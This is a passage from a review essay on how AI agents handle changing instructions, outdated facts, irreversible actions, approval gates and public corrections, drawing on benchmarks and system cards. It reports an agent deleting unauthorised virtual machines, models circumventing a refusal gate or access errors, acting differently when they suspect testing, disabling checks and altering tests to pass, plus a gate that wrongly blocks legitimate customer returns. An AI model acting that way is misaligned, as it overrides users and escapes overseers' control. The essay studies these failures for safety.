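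The researchers first measured the length of the model's uninterrupted reasoning. They then repeated the run and inserted the update at points between 10 and 90 per cent of that length. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent, and the drop was generally larger when the update came later.

When the update came at the 30 per cent point, about 80 per cent of the resulting errors involved what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt. The model read the update, but its reasoning raised doubts about whether the update was correct, and it carried on with the old problem even though its instructions included a warning to expect updates. OpenAI's GPT-OSS seldom did this.

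The remedy was to add a short passage after the update, in the model's voice, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the loss on the two easier mathematics sets, but not on competition mathematics or programming. A developer should add such a passage only when the message is from the user, because a web page can contain text that looks like an update.

With this passage added, models usually used fewer tokens in total than if they had started again. Users can also interrupt to ask for a faster answer. On hard problems, some models then stopped reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent.

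### Users who change the request

An agent interrupted partway through a task on a website has already clicked buttons and filled in forms, whereas a model given a task piece by piece in a conversation has only its earlier answers to revise. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) rewrote 165 tasks on simulated websites so that the user first made an incomplete, mistaken or overly strict request, then sent a message adding the missing detail, correcting the mistake or withdrawing the extra condition. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when that message arrived at different points relative to the length of a run without it.

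| When the message arrived | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 13.9% | 13.3% |
| 20% of the way through | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| 60% | 54.5% | 41.2% |
| 80% | 57.0% | 42.4% |

A later message didn't lower Opus's scores and lowered Sonnet's only slightly. This differs from the result for reasoning models, perhaps because Zou and colleagues intended their messages to add information without making earlier progress useless.

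The kind of change made little difference to Opus. When the message came at the 60 per cent point, the researchers' counts imply that Opus completed 55 per cent of tasks after an addition, 54 per cent after a correction and 52 per cent after a withdrawal. When they spread a mixture of changes over three messages, it completed 42 per cent. The researchers compared these results with those of agents that never got the message, not agents that knew the full request from the start, so many of the failures may just reflect difficult websites.

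An agent may acknowledge a change and still act on the old information. In one task, the user wanted to compare walking and driving times from central Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University, then changed the starting point to Randyland, a museum. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it edited the field and recalculated the route before answering.

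### Facts that go out of date

Often nobody tells an agent that earlier information is out of date. For example, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant shouldn't plan a bicycle commute for that week.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases like this, with the two relevant conversations hidden among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in all. In half of the measurements, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives. In the other half, it changes one fact and so undermines another, as the injury does. The paper compares these two kinds of change rather than the time between the two messages.

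They asked three separate questions about each case. The first was a direct question about whether the old fact still held. The second was worded as if it did, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third was a request for help that depended on the current situation, such as a commute plan, and mentioned neither fact.

| System | Kind of change | Recognised it when asked | Rejected the false assumption | Used the new fact unprompted |
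|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same fact | 92.0% | 30.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Related fact | 69.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Same fact | 35.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Related fact | 9.0% | 2.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | Same fact | 91.0% | 78.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | Related fact | 89.0% | 75.0% | 43.0% |

Gemini could usually tell that a fact was out of date, but it mostly went along with users who assumed it was still true. Some of the cases are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is supposed to infer that the user has moved. But the user could be on holiday, so a careful assistant might ask.

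An assistant can store a new fact without updating the old one it affects. LightMem, a program that manages an assistant's memory, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5 per cent of the questions that mentioned the old fact. But when new evidence came in and LightMem had the matching old entry in view, it marked only 3.3 per cent of those entries for updating. Chao and colleagues therefore built CUPMEM, which decides as soon as news arrives whether to keep each affected fact, replace it, or mark it as outdated or unknown. It also looks for related facts that the news might undermine, much as Doyle's program followed justifications. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent, but even with it GPT-4o-mini used the new facts unprompted less often than Gemini did without such a program.

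A system that discards memories too readily would lose some that are still valid. Each of the 100 cases in *PACMI* (2026) therefore includes a related memory that is still valid. Each case also has a chain of three memories, in which the second depends on an outdated first memory and the third depends on the second.

An agent may also hold an outdated belief about how its environment works. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) stores such beliefs as testable rules of the form "under condition C, action A produces result Y". The agent can use a rule only after independent observations support it. It narrows or suspends the rule after a counterexample, and may retire it after repeated ones. In a simulated grid whose rules changed without notice, the agent revised its outdated rules and recovered. The method suits lasting changes better than a single email, because the agent can't rely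 on a new rule until several episodes support it.

### Training on tasks that change

Most training tasks stay still while the agent works, and writing changing ones by hand is slow. Yang and colleagues built DynaWeave to convert existing tasks automatically:

1. A language model proposes events that could affect the task. The user might change the request, a resource might become unavailable, or outside news such as a typhoon warning might upset the plan.
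2. For each event, the system specifies the effect, the trigger and what the agent will see. Some events come with a full notice, some with a partial one, and some with none. Another guest might take a hotel room just after the agent has checked that it is free, for example.
3. The system puts the events in a workable order, so that a service can't recover before it has failed.
4. It adjusts the program that checks the result. If the user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the checker expects the new time but keeps every other requirement.
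5. It tests the new checker, which should reject a solution that ignores the event and accept one that adapts.

The researchers collected 2,095 successful runs by a larger model and fine-tuned three small Qwen3.5 models on them. They then tested the models on three benchmarks that weren't part of the training: Gaia2; CostBench, where the cost or availability of travel-planning tools changes; and ToolMaze, where tools fail.

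| Test | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2, overall score | 0.4 → 1.3 | 3.3 → 5.0 | 4.6 → 8.5 |
| CostBench, tasks completed | 3.0% → 70.3% | 72.4% → 90.8% | 86.8% → 92.4% |
| ToolMaze, overall score | 18.5 → 23.5 | 26.3 → 30.0 | 30.6 → 32.3 |

Much of this improvement may come from better tool use in general. The smallest model's invalid tool calls on CostBench fell from 19.8 to 0.2 per cent, and the model also improved on ToolMaze when no tool failed. On Gaia2, the largest model gained mainly in search and execution, while its adaptability score rose only from 0 to 2.1 per cent and its time score from 0 to 1.0 per cent. The trained models were compared with untrained ones, so the results don't show how much an agent would gain from training on the same tasks without the events.

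The mix of events in the training examples mattered, though. The 4-billion-parameter model completed 87.1 per cent of the CostBench tasks when trained on about half of the examples, but 50.4 per cent when trained on the same number with none in which the user changed the request, which is worse than with no training.

### Which mistake is commonest

None of these experiments counts missed events, unchanged plans and leftover effects in the same runs, but the data suggest that the most common mistake depends on whether the agent is notified of the change.

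Some of the failures in ToolMaze are temporary, and the agent can get past them by trying again. GPT-5.5 completed 67 per cent of the tasks when a temporary failure came with an error message, but only 17 per cent when the tool returned a wrong result without one. The main difficulty without an error message is probably noticing the failure. When the failure was permanent and the agent needed another way to do the task, GPT-5.5 completed 27 per cent even with an error message. An agent can therefore fail to find a new plan even when it has been clearly told about the failure.

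Other tests in which the agent receives the news had similar results. The reasoning models in Wu and colleagues' experiment mostly read the update and then disregarded it. In STALE, Gemini recognised changes more often than it used them, but recognition was tested with a direct question, which prompts a model to look for a change it might otherwise miss. GPT-5.4 often failed to recognise the change even when asked.

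An agent that acknowledges a change hasn't necessarily adapted to it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with simulated customers who switched goals in the middle of a conversation. In the newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged 92 per cent of the switches without passing the customer to a person, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 79 per cent. Yet Claude had the higher task score, 70 per cent against 60, though both models are now old.

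Researchers have measured leftover effects least. The Pittsburgh map is a single case, and Gaia2 fails a run for any missing change without recording which kind of mistake caused it. Rolling back to before the earliest conflict is meant to remove these effects, but it helps only once the agent has recognised the conflict.

A test could count all three mistakes by combining two of these methods. Rana and colleagues separately time the agent's acknowledgement, its first relevant tool call and the final result, and the contracts in Async-RBench specify which earlier work has to change. In Kaida's case, the test would record whether the agent opened the email, added an appointment at four, and deleted the one at three.

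## Which actions can be undone, and do agents avoid the rest?

An agent that deletes Kaida's three o'clock appointment by mistake can put it back in the calendar. If it has also told the estate agent that nobody is coming at three, someone else may have taken the slot, and restoring the calendar entry won't get it back. The case for acting provisionally depends on how many of an agent's actions can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 tools that agents use and tested, for some of them, whether the usual ways of undoing their effects work.

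### Five levels of reversibility

Their scale resembles the four action classes of Zhai and colleagues, but adds a level for effects the agent can't repair by itself.

| Level | What it means | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action changes nothing | Act | 333 |
| Restorable | The agent can put back the old state exactly | Act, then notify the user | 31 |
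| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without explicit authorisation | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, only 49 (24 per cent) make changes that can be undone or compensated for. More than half make irreversible changes. These figures don't reflect how often agents use each tool.

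An exact restoration has to meet three conditions:

1. Someone has recorded the old state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The agent already has the power to write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Under the condition about outsiders, sending them content counts as irreversible even if the sender can delete the message later. This rule is stricter than the one Zhai and colleagues use.

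A tool's name often isn't enough to determine its level, since the same database tool may read a record or delete it. Waghmare and Sufi's program therefore also checks what the agent is asking the tool to do, and treats any tool it doesn't know as irreversible. A developer can move an action to the restorable level by having the system save a copy first. If the copy fails, the action returns to its original level. Saving a copy never lowers the level of a disclosure.

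Many tools come with labels. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets providers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for example. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own levels, and the results differed from their classification for 118 of 481 tools. An agent that relied on the labels would have used 20 tools without the approval that the classification requires, and would have unnecessarily asked for approval to use 41 others.

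Their own classification is uncertain too. They drafted it with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Only 75 of the ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable, Sufi agreed about one and put the other 30 at higher levels. Sufi approved most of the ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions, so the review was not an independent check. Still, most of the disagreements were in the same direction, and if the review is more accurate than the draft, very few actions are exactly reversible.

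### When restoring the old state destroys newer work

Suppose an agent edits one paragraph of a report, a colleague then edits another paragraph, and the agent's edit turns out to be wrong. If the agent restores its copy of the original file, it removes its mistake but also the colleague's work.

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing the edit, using four versions of a text file in each situation. The results were the same for all four versions.

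| What the colleague did after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

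The safer methods sometimes leave the mistake in place for a person to fix. The merge did best, but it only works on text.

The same problem arose with Git, the system most programmers use to record versions of their code. A common undo command removes the latest commit, or saved set of changes. If a colleague has made a commit since the agent's, the command removes the colleague's commit from the history instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file stays on the disk. In a database trial, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but it also destroyed the new row.

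A check that compares only the state before the mistake with the state after the undo would pass the database trial. An agent also has to check that its undo preserves what other people have done in the meantime. Sagas address this problem with compensating actions.

In other trials, whether an action could be undone depended on details that an agent may not know. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. The versions and test methods differed, so the browsers themselves may not explain the difference, but an agent can't assume that closing a tab is harmless.

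These were small, selected trials, and nobody else was writing during the undo. They show that particular methods can fail, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

There is little other evidence on how well agents recover. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 offer any kind of rollback, which can mean restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished job, or reversing an effect on the outside world. None of the works reports how often recovery succeeds after stored information has gone wrong, or what resources it takes. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for research on rollback, so their search method probably doesn't explain the shortage.

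### How often a gate would interrupt

If many actions can't be undone, a developer can add a gate, a program that pauses the agent before a risky action and asks the user. Waghmare and Sufi tested their gate on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, doing tasks such as banking, office work and customer service. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had hidden instructions in something the agent read, and the other 1,209 were harmless.

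The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. They then worked out where different gates would have paused the agent.

| When the gate asks | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 | Requests in the 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before actions with severe effects | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
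| By reversibility level, with a rule about data leaving the system | 29 | 1,904 |

Because of its rule about data, the gate paused more actions than the simple rule of asking before every change. Once the agent has read any data, the gate treats every later action that could send information out, including opening a web page, as irreversible unless the developer has approved the destination. When opening a web page counted as ordinary reading instead, the gate paused 18 of the 29 actions, no more than the simple rule did.

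The result doesn't show that the gate prevents all attacks, because nobody refused a request in these replays and the researchers left out 18 successful attacks that they couldn't tie to a single action.

The requests were also frequent, at about 1.6 per harmless run, or more than one for every five tool calls. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without interrupting anyone. When the researchers assumed that the system made adding text to a private file reversible by saving a copy first, the number of requests in harmless runs fell only from 1,904 to 1,903. Other kinds of backup might prevent more requests, but a backup can't undo a payment or a sent message.

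### Looking for a way back before acting

A gate could refuse an action when it finds no way to reverse it, without asking the user. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built such a gate for customer-service agents. It works as follows:

1. A person lists in advance which tools can undo which others, under what conditions and with what loss.
2. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR uses the list and the current records to look for a sequence of steps that would reverse it.
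3. It gives each step a score from 0 to 1. The score is w × (1 − loss), where w is the list author's confidence in that entry. If a condition for the undo doesn't hold, or the action is irreversible, the score is 0.
4. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step. POLAR refuses the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

Suppose the author is 0.95 confident that cancelling a booking undoes it, and counts the cancellation fee as a loss of 0.10. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, so POLAR lets the agent book. With a loss of 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would refuse. POLAR doesn't test whether the cancellation would work.

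The researchers tested POLAR with six models in three simulated businesses, with 150 runs for each combination. The table shows how much POLAR changed the average task score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Nemotron-9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
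| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

POLAR improved eight of the 18 combinations. It mostly helped the weaker models, possibly because they made more mistakes for it to block, and it hurt Qwen3.5-27B in every combination that included it. In the shop, it blocked GPT-OSS-120B from processing returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times. Customers often want these actions, which can be correct even though they are hard to reverse.

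Even the gains for the airline may not come from the search. In a further test with Qwen3-8B, POLAR could accept only exact inverses. The airline's list contained none, so POLAR refused nearly every change, yet the score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full search. The task score also doesn't measure prevented harm, since nobody checked which of the blocked actions would have been harmful.

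### Looking for evidence that an action is wrong

An agent that could reliably tell whether an action is right would have much less to undo. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, argue that agents usually look for evidence that an action is right when they should look for evidence that it is wrong. A wrong action can pass every check that looks only for supporting evidence.

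Their example is a user who asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among those who attended. The agent confirms the amount and finds the guest list on the invitation, but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. Their method, BlackSwan, holds back any action that would change something and makes the agent go through three steps:

1. **Expect.** The agent states what the action should achieve. Here, everyone who was at the dinner should get a request for an equal share.
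2. **Suspect.** It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, and ties each one to a part of the code it is about to run. The list of names might include someone who didn't come, for instance.
3. **Test.** It looks for evidence on each suspicion, using only what it already knows and actions that change nothing, such as reading the guests' messages.

If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent drops the action and writes another, which goes through the same steps. Otherwise it goes ahead, even if reading can't settle a suspicion.

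The researchers tested this in AppWorld, where agents carry out requests using nine simulated apps. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, the share of tasks completed on the harder set of 417 was:

| Method | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| Look for evidence that the action is right (ACCORD) | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| Look for evidence that it is wrong (BlackSwan) | 84.7% | 81.5% |

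The researchers got the ACCORD figures by running their own version of that method, whose inventors reported 69.8 per cent. BlackSwan also did better than both alternatives with three other models, and it raised success on a simulated shopping site from 38.1 to 50.8 per cent.

The agent has to write down its suspicions before it looks for evidence. In a test without extended reasoning, agents that did so completed 81.6 per cent of tasks. Agents that formed their suspicions as they went along completed 72.7 per cent, almost the same share as agents that instead looked for supporting evidence as they went along.

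BlackSwan rejected 54.4 per cent of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4 per cent for ACCORD. Some of BlackSwan's rejections must have been false alarms, but the agent dealt with them by checking and redrafting, without asking the user. BlackSwan also needed more computing than acting at once, between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much on the three models where it helped most.

BlackSwan can't settle an ambiguous request, because reading more won't show what the user meant. The same suspicion may then keep coming back, which Oh and colleagues suggest treating as a sign that the agent should ask. BlackSwan also depends on the reading being harmless, but Waghmare and Sufi point out that a database command beginning with SELECT, which normally reads data, can call a function that does something else.

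### OpenAI's tests of accidental destruction

Developers test whether their models accidentally destroy data, and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. OpenAI's tests have changed from card to card, so the scores don't form a single trend.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) covers two abilities. The first is completing work without destroying the user's changes. The second, which is harder, is undoing the agent's own changes while leaving the user's alone, after a long run in which the agent and a simulated user have both changed files.

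| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work while undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.5 was much better at undoing actions than the earlier models, but it still failed about half the time on these deliberately difficult cases. Only mistakes that the agent both catches and cleanly undoes count towards the 75 per cent threshold given earlier for acting provisionally.

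OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a test in which agents had to complete tasks without overwriting changes and data testers had planted. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts urging caution, but trained GPT-5.6 to do without them so that it could work more independently. This may explain some of the drop.

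An agent that did nothing would get a perfect score for avoidance, so OpenAI also counted how often the model finished the task correctly without overwriting anything. Both models scored 0.44. In nearly four runs out of ten, then, Sol didn't overwrite the user's data but also didn't finish the task correctly.

### The wrong virtual machines

The GPT-5.6 card also describes a case from OpenAI's own use of Sol. A user authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Later it acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

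OpenAI says the model behaves this way because it is too eager to finish the task and reads instructions too permissively, assuming that it may do anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is part of the cause, and has seen stronger effects when the developer's instructions emphasise persistence. It says the behaviour is rare overall, but advises users to supervise the model's work, particularly on long tasks.

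Asking for general permission to delete virtual machines would not have prevented this deletion, because the user had already given it. The agent needed to ask about these particular machines. With BlackSwan's method, the agent might have caught the mistake without involving the user. One obvious suspicion is that these may not be the machines the user named, and the agent could have tested that by rereading the request.

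### Destruction is rarer, but other irreversible mistakes remain

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a broader test. Agents work in realistic email, messaging, sales and other office applications, where unclear instructions and similar-looking items make mistakes easy. Every task has a safe solution. OpenAI ran the test with and without its confirmation policy, the instructions on when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

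| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go) | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

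Neither model destroyed anything when it had the policy. The remaining mistakes were mostly payments and disclosures, which a backup can't reverse. The policy greatly reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions but barely changed how often Astra leaked data, perhaps because an agent that doesn't realise it is disclosing something has no reason to ask.

A model that scores zero on a test may still destroy data at other times. OpenAI makes this point about its tests generally, and a model may also behave better when it suspects that it is being tested. In a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. Astra got 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol got 73. This category covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without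 approval. Astra still got fewer flags than Sol when OpenAI left out the cases where either model showed awareness of a test.

A gate also works only if the agent accepts its decisions. In another OpenAI test, a second model refused to let the agent run a command. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, usually by attempting something similar, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error in the application, Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent.

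Anthropic measures different things, so its figures can't be compared with OpenAI's. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that it recognises these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. If so, better labels on dangerous tools won't prevent all such actions, because the model already has the information the labels would give it.

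Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 took unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. These actions, some of which involved disabled checks, were aimed at finishing the user's task. The figure doesn't come from a test designed to provoke mistakes, and it doesn't measure how often the model destroyed data.

### False alarms and missed harm

Every safeguard in this section sometimes stops an action that was fine. When POLAR wrongly refuses a return, the customer doesn't get their money back. A false suspicion in BlackSwan uses extra computation, which the user may notice only as a short delay. A needless request for approval takes up a person's time and makes careless approvals more likely.

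The measured number of requests makes it possible to estimate when asking is worthwhile. Let s be the share of runs in which the agent would do something harmful, h the share of those cases in which the user notices and refuses, and L the loss from the harm. Let r be the number of requests per run and c the cost of each. Asking pays if:

s × h × L > r × c

Waghmare and Sufi's gate made about 1.57 requests per harmless run. If the user spends 30 seconds on each, that is 47 seconds per run. Suppose a harmful action would take 40 hours to repair, and the user always catches it. Asking then saves time overall if at least one run in about 3,000 would go wrong. If the repair takes only an hour, the threshold rises to about one run in 76. If the user catches only half of the harmful actions, both thresholds double.

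The formula also shows why a gate has to change as models improve. If a new model makes half as many harmful mistakes, the same requests are worthwhile only when the average harm is twice as great. OpenAI has also started to count unnecessary questions as a fault. One of its test environments checks whether an agent asks for confirmation when the task is clear and no rule requires asking.

Choosing better moments to ask can help more than asking less often. In the replayed runs, the gate with the rule about data made only nine more requests than the gate that asked before every change, and paused 11 more harmful actions. The gate that asked only about severe effects saved the user more than 800 requests, but missed 20 of the 29 harmful actions.

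A developer could combine the designs. The agent would first look for evidence against its own action and correct any mistake it found. The only drawback of this check for the user is a delay. The agent would then ask for approval only if the action is hard to recover from or irreversible, and would name exactly what it is about to change, such as "delete machines 5, 6 and 7" rather than "delete three virtual machines". Nobody has yet tested this combination, so it isn't clear how many of the 1,904 requests would remain.

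## Should a correction be announced, and do models announce their own?

An agent that checks its actions carefully will still make some mistakes, and it may discover one later. Suppose it puts a sales total of $48,000 in a shared report, then finds ten minutes later that it counted an invoice twice and the total is $41,000. It can correct the figure silently, or correct it and tell people that the old one was wrong.

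Those who favour silent replacement point out that most outputs that get replaced never influenced anybody. Live captions may change several times within a sentence, and a notice about each change would distract viewers more than the changes do. A user who gets 30 trivial notices a day may also skip an important one.

Those who favour a visible record reply that someone may already have acted on the earlier version. If the finance director copied $48,000 into a slide during those ten minutes, overwriting the report doesn't change the slide. A director who later checks the report will find $41,000 and won't know whether the report changed or the figure was miscopied.

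### Who could have relied on it?

The two sides mostly have different kinds of output in mind. An agent can decide whether to announce a correction by asking who could have relied on the earlier version and whether it can reach them.

| Earlier output | Who could have relied on it | Suitable correction |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong figure in a draft that only the agent has seen | Nobody | Replace it silently |
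| A caption that stayed on the screen for half a second | Viewers, but only briefly | Replace it silently |
| A wrong total in a reply that the user has read | The user | Correct it openly in the next reply |
| A wrong total in a report that five colleagues have opened | Those colleagues | Send each of them a message |
| A wrong figure on a public web page | Unknown readers | Put a dated correction on the page |

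If the agent doesn't know who relied on the error, it can still estimate whether a notice is worth sending. Let r be the chance that a given reader relied on it, h the time a notice would save such a reader, and c the time it takes to read the notice. A notice saves time overall if:

r × h > c

Suppose one reader in 50 used the wrong total and would lose 30 minutes because of it. A notice then saves 0.02 × 30 minutes, or 36 seconds, per reader on average, so it is worth sending if people can read it in 20 seconds. For a spelling mistake, the loss is close to zero, so the agent should fix it without sending a notice.

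Anthropic has used changelogs to announce corrections to its own safety reports. Six days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company added a changelog at the front that gives both the old and the new wording of a mistaken description of a token limit. The changelog in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the same model with different safeguards) lists corrections to errors such as wrong model names on figures, but covers minor formatting changes in a single line. Readers who saved the first version of a report won't see its changelog unless they return to the report.

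### Withdrawn information keeps some of its influence

Even people who read a correction may go on using what it withdrew. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and they usually study it with a story about a warehouse fire:

1. Participants read 10 to 15 statements about the fire, one after another. An early statement blames carelessly stored flammable liquids.
2. Some participants later read that flammable liquids did not cause the fire. Others get no correction, and a third group never reads about the liquids at all.
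3. Everyone answers questions that require some inference, such as what could have caused the explosions. The researchers look for answers that rely on the liquids.

A correction usually makes people rely on the false cause less than they would without one, but often still more than people who never read about it, according to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* The share of the influence that remains is:

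remaining influence = (C − N)/(U − N)

Here U is the average number of answers that rely on the false cause when nobody corrects it, C is the average after a correction, and N is the average among people who never read the false cause. If these averages were 5, 3 and 1, the correction would leave (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or half, of the false cause's influence.

Forgetting doesn't fully explain the effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes earlier experiments in which it persisted in people who remembered the correction and in those who had been warned beforehand that misinformation tends to linger. *You don't have to tell a story!* gives two main explanations. People may fail to build the correction into their mental picture of the event, or they may recall the false version without the correction.

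If the first explanation is right, people are tempted to keep blaming the flammable liquids because they have no other cause for the explosions. Johnson and Seifert, who ran the best-known version of the warehouse experiment in 1994, found that people relied on the false cause less when the correction supplied another, such as arson. So when an agent retracts a figure, it should also give the right one if it has it. If it knows only that $48,000 is wrong, it should say so at once and expect some people to keep using that number until it sends a better one.

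The format of a correction seems to matter less. Researchers have variously recommended starting with the myth, starting with the fact, or giving only the fact. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* compares these three formats in four experiments and concludes that the choice has a limited effect. A correction doesn't have to be a story either, as the title of the experiment on narrative corrections indicates. A plain message would do: "The total is $41,000, not $48,000. I counted one invoice twice." The second sentence lets readers check whether the same invoice affected anything else they use.

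Whether the error was positive or negative also matters. In the first study of *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID-19*, corrections countered the persuasive effect of positive misinformation, but some of the effect of negative misinformation persisted. This was because the negative claims had a stronger effect on attitudes to begin with; the corrections were about equally powerful in both cases. An agent that wrongly reports that a supplier is going bankrupt may therefore do more lasting damage than one that wrongly reports that the supplier is thriving.

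If a notice in the sales report removes only half of the error's influence, it saves about 18 seconds per reader, which no longer justifies 20 seconds of reading, though a better-worded notice might. The influence that remains after a correction also weakens the case for acting provisionally when the action is a statement that people will reason from. Editing the report takes the agent almost no effort, but it doesn't fully undo the error.

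### A frank agent can look less reliable

The experiments on continued influence used written accounts of events, so they don't show how people react when an AI system corrects itself. Frequent corrections might make users trust it less, even when they should trust it more. Suppose, for example, that two agents each give 100 answers and each gets ten wrong.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes it announces | 8 | 2 |
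| Answers it leaves standing | 92 | 98 |
| Wrong answers among those | 2 | 8 |
| Chance that a standing answer is wrong | 2.2% | 8.2% |

Users see agent A admit four times as many mistakes as agent B, but an answer A has not withdrawn is much more likely to be right than one B has not withdrawn. A developer who asks users only how much they trust each agent could therefore choose B. A better measure would be how often users accept right answers and reject wrong ones, with and without visible corrections.

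The comparison assumes that every announced mistake was a real mistake. A model trained to retract more may also withdraw correct answers, as Llama did in Yang and Jia's experiment.

### Paying a model to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to train models to report their own faults. After answering, the model writes a separate report, which OpenAI calls a confession, on whether the answer complied with its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the answer.

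Rewarding a model's report separately from its answer removes a reason to hide faults. Suppose a model earns 10 points for making a program pass its tests, but does it by altering the tests. If one grade covered both the answer and the report, the model could lose those points by admitting what it did. With separate rewards, it keeps them and earns more for telling the truth. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way. The model often confessed to faults that its answer had left out, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

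The method makes cheating easier for a developer to find, but it doesn't in itself discourage cheating, since the altered tests still earn their 10 points. It also depends on the model recognising what it did wrong, and Yang and Jia found that small models usually represent a wrong answer as correct just after writing it. A confession may also reach the developer but not the user, who needs it because they still have the faulty program.

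### Do models report flaws in their own work?

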